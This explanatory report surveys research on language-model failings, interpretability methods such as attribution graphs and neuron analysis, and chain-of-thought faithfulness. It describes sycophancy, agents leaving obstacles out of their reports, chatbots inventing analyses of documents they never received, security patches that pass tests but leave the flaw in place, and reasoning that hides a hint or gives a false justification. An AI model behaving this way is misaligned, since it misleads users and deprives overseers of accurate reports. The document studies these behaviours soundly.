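Models used to miscount the Rs in "strawberry", much as DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". Much of the improvement probably comes from spelling the word out before counting, as DeepSeek-R1 did, which works for any word the model can spell. Models may also have learned the strawberry answer itself, because the question spread so widely that newer training text is likely to contain it. A correct count of the Rs in "strawberry" is therefore weaker evidence of skill than a correct count in a random word.

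The reversal curse has weakened but not disappeared. A model with this failing can learn a fact in one direction and be unable to produce it in the other. Suppose the only relevant sentence in the training text is "The composer of *Winter Harbor* is Ada Brandt" (both names are made up). Pretraining raises the probability of "Ada Brandt" after "The composer of *Winter Harbor* is", but does little to raise the probability of "*Winter Harbor*" after "Ada Brandt composed", because the names never appeared in that order. The model may then answer "Who composed *Winter Harbor*?" correctly and fail on "What did Ada Brandt compose?"

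The reversal curse affects much-discussed facts less, since the training text usually states them in both orders. Search also helps, because a retrieved page puts both names into the model's input. Reasoning is a less reliable remedy for the reversal curse than for letter-counting errors. A model can spell out a word it has been given, but to work backwards from Ada Brandt it first has to generate *Winter Harbor* as a candidate. Queen and Zou describe the reversal curse as a structural limit, and it may have outlasted the letter-counting problem because reasoning helps less reliably with it.

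This means that a model that fails to answer a question may still have the fact in its parameters, and a user may be able to get it by asking in the opposite direction.

### Models that prefer their own answers

Developers often use one language model to grade the output of others. A model shows self-preference if it rates its own output above equally good output from elsewhere. Queen and Zou found that this bias had strengthened, whereas grading models' preference for longer answers had weakened. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, which found that more capable models were no less biased toward their own work and that capability could make the bias worse.

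A plausible explanation is that the same parameters produce the answer and the grade. Post-training gives a model certain habits of wording, structure and reasoning, and its own answers already follow them. The model is also likely to miss mistakes it would make itself. Greater capability would not remove either cause. Developers can correct a preference for length more easily, because they can measure length and check whether it affects the grades.

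Self-preference matters most when the judge rates the quality of an essay or a piece of advice. It has less scope to affect results in a test like AA-Omniscience, where the grading model marks short factual answers as correct or incorrect. Still, a ranking that relies on a single judge can favor models that write like that judge, so using judges from several developers would be a sensible precaution.

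### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. For example, a model may praise a piece of work more when the user says they like it. To test for this, a researcher can submit the same poem twice, saying once that they like it and once that they dislike it. Since the poem is the same, any warmer praise when they say they like it is caused by the stated opinion.

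Post-training can produce this behavior if people give higher ratings to answers that please them and developers train the model on those ratings. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o a few days after release because users complained that the chatbot was enthusiastic about any idea, even plainly harmful ones. As Губайловский recounts, the company admitted that it had relied too heavily on users' immediate reactions.

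The claim in Губайловский's headline that models "flatter more and more" is accurate for this one form of sycophancy but misleading as a description of all forms. Queen and Zou tested eleven findings on sycophancy and deception combined, and six had expired. The expired findings include another well-known form of sycophancy, abandoning a correct answer when challenged.

The two forms may have moved in opposite directions because one is easier to train away. A developer can check whether a model kept a correct answer by comparing it with an answer key. No key exists for how much praise a poem deserves, so the user's rating is often the only signal. The same problem arises with personal advice. Fortune (2026) describes a study that compared chatbots' replies with those of people on a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly. One user had left trash hanging on a tree branch in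 a park with no trash cans. ChatGPT blamed the park and called the user "commendable" for looking for one, while a person wrote in a popular reply that visitors are expected to take their trash home.

### Holding on to a correct answer

How a user challenges a model affects whether it keeps a correct answer. University of Arizona researchers tested seven models in long conversations with repeated false statements. GPT-3.5 was the most likely to reaffirm them and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the least, according to the university's *Study: Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument*. All seven did worse on obscure topics, which fits the evidence that models are least reliable about facts that rarely appear in their training text.

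Some of the models switched between accepting and rejecting the same false statement during a conversation, a pattern the researchers call "reverberation". A user who stopped while the model was accepting the statement would leave with the false version. Other errors were easy to correct, and GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 did so every time they were given a second chance. DeepSeek-R1 also ranked as the most persuadable under increasingly argumentative prompts, but that ranking means little because it came mostly from sarcastic answers that the researchers could not interpret reliably.

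Marvin Slepian, the senior researcher, says the same faults remained unfixed over the three years of the study. The study can't show whether this is still true in late 2026, because the newest of its seven models, DeepSeek-R1, dates from January 2025. Such delays are common. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) reports that the models in comparative studies had a median age of 474 days at publication.

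*Who Flips?*, a 2026 paper on seven frontier models, provides better evidence that the failing survives in another form. After a model answered a multiple-choice question correctly, it received a coherent argument for one of the wrong options, without the social pressure of an insistent user. Across questions in 57 subjects, the steadiest model gave up 17.5% of its correct answers and the least steady gave up 97.3%.

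This is consistent with Queen and Zou's reruns of earlier tests, because a model can learn to resist a bare "Are you sure?" and still give way to a well-made argument. Dutta and colleagues likewise found that rewording a challenge changed how often models gave in. So if a finding about one kind of challenge no longer holds, that is little evidence about the other kinds.

A model should sometimes change its answer when a user disagrees, because users are sometimes right. But a model that drops 97% of its correct answers when given a plausible argument is not evaluating the argument well. If a user persuades such a model, its agreement provides almost no evidence that the user is right.

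### Agents that leave out what went wrong

Some failings become important only when models take on new kinds of work, such as acting as agents. An agent carries out a task in many steps, using tools to open files, search the web or run code. The person who assigned the task often reads only the final report, so its accuracy matters as much as the work.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that, in two tests, the two new models failed more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Added instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions, which suggests that the models can report obstacles but often don't by default. On most of the company's alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as intended, the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra, and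 they took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks.

An omission like this need not involve a false statement. Liu and colleagues' proposed formula for hallucination tests each claim in an output, so a report that omits the missing file can pass if everything else in it is true. The reader still wrongly believes that the agent used all the material it was given. Checking each claim in the report would not correct that belief. The reader would need a record of which files the agent opened and which steps failed.

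A related failing does produce false statements. *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) describes chatbots that respond to a failed upload by analyzing the document anyway. In OpenAI's tests, its o3 model answered 86.7% of questions about images that the testers had deleted. The model dates from 2025, so the figure should not be applied to current ones. Hetzscholdt blames incentives, since users notice and criticize a refusal, while an invented analysis looks like success. This explanation resembles Kalai and colleagues' argument about tests that reward guessing, but a newsletter essay is weak evidence for it.

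A model's work can also look finished when the problem remains. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious security flaws in real software. They counted a repair as successful only if it closed every known way of exploiting the flaw without wrongly changing what the program did. Both models had a low success rate, often repairing only some of the vulnerable code or adding fragile checks that satisfied the tests but left the underlying flaw in place.

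The six flaws were unusually complex, and some of the prompts deliberately contained incorrect or incomplete information, so the results are of little use for judging routine programming. They do show why passing a test is limited evidence that a repair worked. Mierczuk and colleagues, who work for the security company 1Password, recommend that engineers who know the code oversee such repairs.

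## How much can be learned about a model's computation

Anyone who downloads an open model can record every number it computes while producing an answer, change any of those numbers and run the model again. No neuroscientist can do this with a brain. Even with the complete record, researchers can only partly explain the model's answers, and mostly just short answers from fairly small models. Outsiders can't get this record for most commercial products, because the companies don't release the weights.

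### Why the weights don't explain an answer

The number of parameters is an obstacle, but a model with a thousandth as many as DeepSeek-V3 would be hardly any clearer, because nothing in its arithmetic is labelled with what it represents, such as "Texas". A language model alternates between attention layers, which move information from one token to another, and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which process the information at each token with large sets of neurons. Every layer takes a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, and adds its result to it. A neuron multiplies these numbers by its weights, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the total.

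A model can represent one concept through the activity of many neurons, and one neuron can contribute to many concepts, which is called distributed representation. Finding a neuron that responds to Texas therefore doesn't show that the model's knowledge of Texas is stored there, or that the neuron does nothing else.

Calculating an output is also different from explaining it. Suppose a model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The calculation shows that these weights and this text give "Austin" a high probability. An explanation would identify what the answer depended on, such as an intermediate step where the model identified the state as Texas. Someone with that explanation could also predict the output if the text named Oakland instead, while someone with only the calculation would have to run the model again.

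### Building an attribution graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe a method for finding such dependencies. They first run the model on a prompt and record its activations. To break these down into units that a person can name, they train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the MLP layers. It has a stock of up to 30 million features, of which only about a hundred are active at any one token. If x<sub>ℓ</sub> is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the activations of that layer's features are

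a<sub>ℓ</sub> = JumpReLU(E<sub>ℓ</sub> x<sub>ℓ</sub>)

where E<sub>ℓ</sub> is a table of learned weights and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The imitation of the MLP output at layer ℓ then adds up contributions from the features of that layer and all earlier ones:

ŷ<sub>ℓ</sub> = D<sub>1→ℓ</sub> a<sub>1</sub> + D<sub>2→ℓ</sub> a<sub>2</sub> + … + D<sub>ℓ→ℓ</sub> a<sub>ℓ</sub>

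where the D tables are also learned. Training minimizes the squared difference between ŷ<sub>ℓ</sub> and the real output, plus a penalty for feature activity. The penalty makes the transcoder describe each token with few features, which are easier to name than a dense mixture. Researchers name a feature by reading passages that activate it, so the labels are their own interpretations.

The transcoder is an imperfect copy of the model's MLP layers. When Ameisen and colleagues used one to replace those layers in an 18-layer test model, the most likely next token matched the original model's in half of the cases. To study a particular prompt, they therefore add "error nodes", which make up the difference between the transcoder's output and that of the original layers, and copy the attention patterns from the original run. These corrections guarantee that the copy gives exactly the same output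 as the original, so the match is not evidence that the two work in the same way.

In the corrected copy, the researchers can calculate how much each feature contributed to each later one. The contribution of a source feature s to a target feature t is

A<sub>s→t</sub> = a<sub>s</sub> × w<sub>s→t</sub>

where a<sub>s</sub> is the activation of the source and w<sub>s→t</sub> is the combined weight of the connections between the two. The target's input is the sum of all such contributions. Suppose a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature, so it contributes 2. If a "say a capital" feature adds 1.5 and everything else subtracts 0.5, the total is 3, and "say Austin" activates if its threshold is lower than that.

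Researchers call the network of features and contributions an attribution graph. It can have millions of connections even for a short prompt. A program removes about nine tenths of the features, which reduces the behavior the graph accounts for by about a fifth, and researchers group similar features by hand.

### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which completes the sentence about Dallas correctly. The model could have worked out the state first or memorized a similar sentence.

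The graph contained a two-step path in which "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, the word "capital" activated "say a capital" features, and both sets of features together activated "say Austin". It also contained a shortcut, with direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin".

The graph describes the copy, so the researchers then changed the features in Claude itself, after settling how to label and group them. Turning down "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Turning down "say a capital" made it output something other than a capital. The researchers also suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features, which they had found by replacing Dallas with Oakland in the prompt. The model then answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still named Dallas.

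These results are good evidence that the features for the state influence the answer. They are weaker evidence about how much the answer normally depends on those features rather than on the shortcut, because the researchers suppressed features by pushing them to negative values well outside their normal range. Some swaps in which the replacement was not a US state also needed a stronger push.

Other researchers have found similar steps in an open model. *ADAG* (2026) tests a system that automatically groups and labels the parts of a graph, using the same question on Llama 3.1 8B. Steering most of the groups shown left the probability of "Austin" at 94 to 97%. Steering the group labeled "Dallas Texas" left it at 52.7%, with "Oklahoma" at 22.1% and "Atlanta" at 11.8%. Atlanta is Georgia's capital and "Oklahoma" is the first word of Oklahoma City, so the shift was toward other states' capitals,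 as in Claude. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the path from city to state to capital directly in neurons, without training a transcoder.

### What the graph leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues gained satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from that quarter, and even in those the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The one-quarter figure applies to one method and one lightweight model, released in October 2024. Each graph explains the choice of a single token, so a 200-token answer would need 200 graphs.

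The method's most serious gap is that it copies attention patterns without explaining them, so a graph can show that information moved from one token to another but not why. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, Claude answered a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended with "B", for 1945. The graph traced the answer to a feature that marks "B" as the correct option, but it did not show how the model had identified 1945 as correct, which is what a person checking the answer would want to know.

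Error nodes are another gap, because they have no inputs and nobody can interpret them. Claude refused a request, written in scrambled capitals and letters, for password-stealing software. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers could not trace the source of the refusal. The graphs also show only active features by default, but an answer may depend on a feature that has been switched off. For example, a familiar name suppresses the features behind Claude's default refusal, and the researchers found those features only by comparing prompts with known and unknown names.

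The copy may also work differently from the original. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in both, the effects one layer later were similar in direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction). The differences grew over later layers. A graph is therefore best treated as a hypothesis until someone tests it in the original model.

### The dispute over neurons

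Researchers accepted the added computation and errors of a second network because individual neurons seemed impossible to interpret. One neuron in an image-recognition network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Neurons in language models also seemed to respond to unrelated subjects, a property called polysemanticity. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts. In 2023, Anthropic researchers rated the interpretability of neurons in a small one-layer model on a 14-point scale, and the median neuron scored 0. That year, OpenAI researchers counted about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable by their most generous measure.

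In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published by the interpretability company Goodfire in October 2026, Nick Cammarata argues that the field misread this evidence. Cammarata started the OpenAI project and, with Chris Olah, found the example that introduced superposition to the field. The new estimates come from preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B and treat a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units, or "poles". About 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood.

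The 90% figure depends heavily on what counts as one job. One neuron first detected the letter pair "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain that pair. Cammarata calls such growth "recursive generalization" and counts the resulting patterns as related. Another neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so the count also depends on how weak an activation the researcher includes. Cammarata warns against treating the number as precise.

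A better test is whether a short description can predict what a neuron does, because it doesn't require counting the neuron's functions. For the companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write descriptions of neurons in another open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Given only the description, a judge model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, though random text is an easy comparison. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that the test allowed them to repair. They concede that some neurons mix unrelated functions.

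Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reached a similar position in November through Anthropic's fellowship program. They examined what a neuron adds to the residual stream, whereas earlier research had mostly examined which texts activate it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active both for John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and for the Gospel writer John. In both cases the neuron promotes "John", which connects the two seemingly unrelated subjects.

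In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This is a share of occasions, not of neurons, so it neither confirms nor contradicts Cammarata's 90%. A neuron could contribute one concept in one text and an unrelated concept in another without ever contributing both at once.

Shone and Dunlap read the outputs with a tool based on a technique from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026). It reveals concepts that a model is ready to put into words. Gurnee and colleagues found that a much larger amount of automatic processing underlies these concepts, and neurons involved in that processing may be harder to read with the same tool.

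The claim that neurons are arbitrary mixtures now looks too strong, at least for the open models these groups examined. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the blogger testingthewaters (2026) points out that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the findings apply to models with undisclosed designs, though some of the findings probably do.

### From readable neurons to a whole answer

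Even if every neuron had an accurate description, a person would still have a very large number of neurons to examine. Tigges and colleagues kept only the 7.8% of neurons with the strongest activations at each token and found that the model's loss, a measure of how far off its predictions are, rose by 2.9%. That still left 320 neurons in each layer. In a model with 40 layers, that would be 12,800 activations per token, or more than 2.5 million for a 200-token answer.

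The problem is worse in larger models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports the same kind of test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. The share of neurons that a model had to keep fell with size, from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest needed about twenty times as many neurons per token. These shares are well above the 7.8% for Goodfire's one model, so Goodfire's result may not be typical.

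Somebody therefore still has to find the few neurons that matter for a particular claim and work out how they combine. This takes more work for facts because models spread them across many neurons. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, though most of those neurons represented related concepts. Like transcoder features, descriptions of neurons also don't explain attention.

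A readable trace could help with hallucination by showing whether a model recalled a fact or guessed. For one of the false birthdays DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai, the trace might show features for dates and for the expected format, but nothing that connects the date to him. The trace could not show whether a recalled fact is true, because a model that learned a false date from its training text might produce it through the same steps as a correct one. Checking the date would require an outside source.

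Neurons can be useful without explaining a whole answer. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used neurons in open models to detect harmful text. The neurons they selected generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviors that researchers had trained into test models.

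Some leading research teams now prioritize such uses. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to explain models completely by breaking them into components. On December 3, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including monitoring models' activations and investigating the causes of unwanted behavior. The team's reasons are mainly about urgency, including recent incidents and a concern that models' written reasoning will reveal less. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind describes a similar change in his team, which now judges its methods by whether they succeed at measurable tasks on current models.

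### What companies keep secret

All of these experiments required access to a model's internals. Anthropic's *open source circuit tracing* tools let outsiders draw and test attribution graphs, but only for open models, including small ones such as Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. With closed models, outsiders face secrecy before they face any scientific difficulty, and companies could remove much of that secrecy by publishing what they already know.

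Outsiders can't answer basic questions about hallucination when a model's training data is undisclosed. They can't count how often a fact appeared in training, which they would need to calculate the singleton rate, or check whether the model had already seen a test's questions.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford University, scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. Developers were especially secretive about the data and computing power used in training, and about the effects of their models after release. The index changed its criteria and added companies between the two editions, so the fall is only a rough measure of growing secrecy. IBM scored 95 in 2025, which shows that a commercial developer can disclose far more than most do.

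Companies can also change a model without telling its users. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, April 2026) is an audit of how ChatGPT responds to people with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. A language model played the user in 20-turn conversations. Graders looked for harmful behavior, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true, and for helpful behavior, such as disagreeing or recommending professional help.

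In early October 2025, the researchers tested an endpoint (a connection that lets other programs use a model) called gpt-5-chat-latest. SpiralBench, an earlier project, had tested the same endpoint in mid-August. The August responses showed about ten times as much harmful behavior as helpful behavior, and the October responses showed roughly the reverse. The comparison covers only 14 opening prompts, and another language model did the grading. However, GPT-4o's results were about the same on both dates, which makes a change behind the GPT-5 endpoint more likely than a difference in how the two groups ran the test. Developers can tell from the word "latest" that the model may change, but not when or how.

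Testing through an endpoint may not even show how the public product behaves at the time of the test. GPT-4o recommended outside help 40 times as often on the ChatGPT website as through the endpoint OpenAI provided for evaluating it. Most researchers test through endpoints because it is cheaper and easier to automate.

When a company withdraws a model, outsiders can no longer repeat earlier tests of it. In *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026) examined 74,029 papers in a large archive of research on language processing. Of these, 20,575 used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. By June 2026, 71.6% of those 20,575 papers had used at least one version that its developer had since marked for retirement, and 34.3% had used at least one that had already been shut down.

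Many of these papers used several models, so some of their experiments can still be repeated after one model is withdrawn. In 1,348 papers, however, every closed model they had used from the three companies was no longer available. Authors often make the problem worse by omitting details. Only 14% of mentions of these models gave the exact version. Anyone can keep a copy of a model with open weights, which avoids the problem of withdrawal, but its developers may still withhold the training data.

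### Whether trust requires an explanation

In an April 2025 essay, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that many of the risks of generative AI follow from opacity. Developers who can't see how a model works inside can't reliably predict harmful behavior, so they struggle to rule it out. They also struggle to find conclusive evidence of the danger, which makes it harder to win support for addressing it.

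People trust many things that nobody can fully explain, as the philosopher Alex John London argued about medical AI in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood how it relieves pain, and it is still uncertain how lithium stabilizes mood, but doctors had evidence that both drugs worked. On London's view, demanding an explanation can do harm if it leads a hospital to choose a less accurate system because its reasoning is easier to follow.

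The comparison with approved drugs works well for a fixed system that does one narrow task, such as detecting a particular disease in scans, but less well for chatbots. Every tablet of an approved drug contains the compound that the trial tested, whereas a company can change a chatbot without changing its name. People also ask chatbots about subjects that no test has covered. Even a good test gives only an error rate, and a user can't tell from that whether a particular answer is wrong.

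Current explanations can't make up for these weaknesses. Lindsey and colleagues say that if their method found no problem in a model, this would be only modest evidence of safety, because the method could easily have missed one. For an ordinary factual question, a recent error rate for the same version of the model on similar questions is a better basis for trust than any current explanation. Amodei's argument is stronger for rare or hidden behavior. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, more tests of the same kind may never reveal the problem, but a partial view of its internal computation might.

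## Whether a model's written reasoning shows how it reached its answer

Reading a model's internal computation takes specialist tools and access to its weights, but many current models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer. Researchers often treat this chain of thought as an explanation of the answer. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought treated the text as a way to interpret the model. Among 42 papers on medical AI, 16 did. Relying on it in this way is safe only if the text is faithful, meaning it reports what led to the answer. Tests in 2025 and 2026 found that the text often leaves out something that changed the answer. How often this happens depends on the model, what influenced the answer and who judges the text.

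### What the training rewards

Developers usually turn a language model into a reasoning model by reinforcement learning on problems with known answers. The model writes its reasoning and then a final answer, and a program scores only the answer. Training then reinforces the attempts that score above average, including all of their reasoning, as in the *TruthRL* experiment. DeepSeek-R1's developers used a method like this.

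Training therefore rewards the reasoning only for the answer that follows it. Suppose a model attempts a problem twice and gives the correct answer, 42, both times. The first time it works through the problem, and the second time it settles on 42 at the start and then generates a derivation that fits. Both attempts receive the same reward. Training favors text that helps the model reach right answers, which is why these models are better at mathematics, but it gives no extra reward for a true account of the process. Developers could not easily add one, because scoring the account would require knowing what happened inside the model.

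### Adding 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues traced a small case in which a model's explanation differs from the computation behind its answer. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, it uses two parallel paths. In the first, which is approximate, features for "something near 36" and "something near 60" lead to a feature for a sum near 92. In the second, which deals only with the last digits, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to a feature for a sum ending in 5, much as a person remembers that 6 and 9 make 15. Together the paths give 95.

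The researchers asked the model for the sum in one word and then asked how it got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. The attribution graph for 95 in this conversation showed the same features as before. The school method also gives 95, so a user would have no reason to doubt the explanation.

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition separately from learning to do it. In their account, it learned to explain addition from training text in which people described carrying the 1, and it learned to add using whatever internal steps made the right number more likely.

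That explanation came after the answer, so it can't have helped to produce it. A chain of thought comes before the answer, so the model can use it, but may not. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes both cases. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, the model's written reasoning included the square root of 64 as an intermediate step, and the researchers found features for that step inside the model. When a problem required the cosine of a large number, the model sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers could find no trace of it. Given a hint about the answer, the model sometimes worked backwards, choosing steps that would lead to that answer. These are a few examples from a 2024 model, and the researchers' method may have missed a calculation that did take place.

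### Planting a hint

Most tests of faithfulness compare a model's answers instead of examining its internals. A researcher asks a question, then asks it again with a hint that points to a particular option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions from a broad academic exam and a graduate-level science test. Young added hints to the questions, and all the hints for a given question pointed to the same wrong option. On average, models switched answers in 20 to 45% of cases, depending on the model. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the written reasoning openly depended on the hint, and found that it did in 69.7% of 10,276 switches. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash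 to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained little of the difference. QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think both have 32 billion parameters, but their rates were 56.3% and 81.0%.

The table shows the rates for each kind of hint. The last column comes from a second method, which searched the reasoning for telltale words such as "professor", then sent only the texts without them to a panel of three other models.

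| Hint | What the prompt told the model | Disclosed, by Sonnet 4 | Disclosed, by word search and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | It had chosen this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| Expert opinion | A Stanford professor in the subject favors this option | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata | Tags on the question list this option as the answer key | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Grading | The automated grader expects this option | 77.7% | 80.6% |
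| Unauthorized access | Someone obtained this answer by breaking into the answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

(A sixth hint moved the wrong option to position A. It caused only 186 switches, and Young left it out of this comparison.)

The two methods differ most on the professor's opinion. Models nearly always mentioned it, but in almost half of the cases Sonnet 4 did not find that their reasoning depended on it. In those cases, a reader would see the opinion noted in passing and then what looks like an independent argument for the same option. The methods also rank models differently. Qwen3.5-27B came seventh by Sonnet 4's judgment, with 68.3%, and first by the other method, with 98.9%. Young asked each model each question only once without a hint, so chance may account for some of the switches.

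Newer closed models also follow hints. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a rerun on Claude models, including Fable 5, and on twenty others. The newer Claude models followed hints less than older ones did, but much more than Anthropic's documentation suggests. Models followed wrong hints less often than correct ones, and were more faithful when they did follow a wrong one. Young cites a more extreme earlier result, in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% on 445 logic puzzles. Perhaps a wrong hint conflicts with the rest of the reasoning, so the model has to address it, while a correct hint can go unmentioned. If so, tests that use only wrong hints, as Young's did, make reasoning look more faithful than it is in ordinary use.

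These studies build on an experiment described in Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), which used similar kinds of hint, some correct and some wrong. In that experiment, models acknowledged the hints much less often. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints in 25% of the cases where it used them, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. For the more troubling hints, such as a statement that the model had gained unauthorized access to a system, the rate was 41% for Claude and 19% for DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning that left out a hint was on average substantially longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so the models were not omitting hints for brevity.

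Young measured a disclosure rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, almost twice the rate Anthropic found. Young's hints were more explicit, the judge used a broader definition of disclosure, and the company serving the model may have updated it. A disclosure rate depends on the hints and the judge as well as the model, so comparing rates across studies is risky.

The method goes back to 2023, when Miles Turpin and colleagues added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer attributed to an authority. The models' answers shifted, but their reasoning didn't mention the features. *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, an essay that criticizes how people use this research, accepts that the result rules out the simplest explanation, in which the question produces the reasoning and the reasoning alone determines the answer.

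Anthropic also tested whether more training would make Claude's reasoning more faithful. Rewarding correct answers to hard mathematics and coding problems at first raised faithfulness by a relative 63% on one set of questions and 41% on another, but faithfulness then leveled off at 28% and 20%. In a further experiment, the researchers rewarded the model for choosing wrong answers that matched a hint. It learned to do so in over 99% of cases, but in most of the test settings its reasoning mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. Often it wrote a false justification for the wrong answer instead. One would expect this if the reward depends only on the answer.

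Real questions seldom contain a planted hint, so these rates don't measure how often everyday reasoning is unfaithful. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning in ordinary prompts. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions but argues for it differently each time. For example, it may say "yes" both when asked whether one river is longer than another and when asked whether it is shorter. At least one of the arguments can't be how the model reached its answer. Reasoning models were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

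### Influences from documents and tools

A planted hint is usually in the user's message, but in many products a model also receives text from web pages, emails or stored notes about the user. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested whether the hint's source matters, using 15 open-weight models with 4 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters. In one scenario, a user asks about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and the model also receives evidence of the user's political leanings. The same evidence appeared either in the user's message or in a tool result. It was either a direct summary of the user's views or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer them.

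The researchers then checked whether the reasoning behind answers that sided with the user stated a decision to tailor the answer, which is a stricter test than whether it mentioned the user's views. In all 15 models, the reasoning stated the decision less often when the evidence came from a tool or was raw material. The difference between the two locations of the evidence ranged from 8 percentage points in GLM 5.2 to 77 in OLMo 3.1-32B.

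For the reader, what matters more is how often an answer follows the user's views without saying so:

silent tailoring = share of answers on the user's side × (1 − share of those that state the decision)

If half of the answers take the user's side and 60% of those state the decision, the silent share is 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%. In every model, this share was higher for evidence in tool results than for evidence in the user's message, by 3 to 21 percentage points. Instructing the models to name the source of each piece of information narrowed the gap in seven models and widened it in four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mostly because the silent share rose for evidence in the user's message.

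Gema and colleagues counted only cases in which the same model took no firm position without the evidence. An answer can still end up on the user's side by chance, in which case the model has no decision to report. The absolute rates also depend on the judge. A second judge found more stated decisions in every model but reproduced the main differences.

### Whether an omission makes the account false

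In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that hint tests count incomplete accounts as false. A model's computation runs in parallel across many neurons, so any account in sentences must leave most of it out. A chain of thought that doesn't mention the hint might still report other factors that affected the answer.

The researchers tested this on three small models, two Llama 3 versions and Gemma 3 4B. The usual hint test classed at least 80% of the reasoning texts as unfaithful. The researchers then replaced each of those texts with three dots. If the answer changed, the text had contributed to it. With the professor hint, the answer changed for roughly 20 to 40% of the texts from Llama 3.2 3B, but mostly for less than 20% of those from the other two models. In another test, the researchers made a model unlearn a single reasoning step. At least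 half of the Llama 3.2 3B texts they could test this way contained a step that changed the answer when the model unlearned it.

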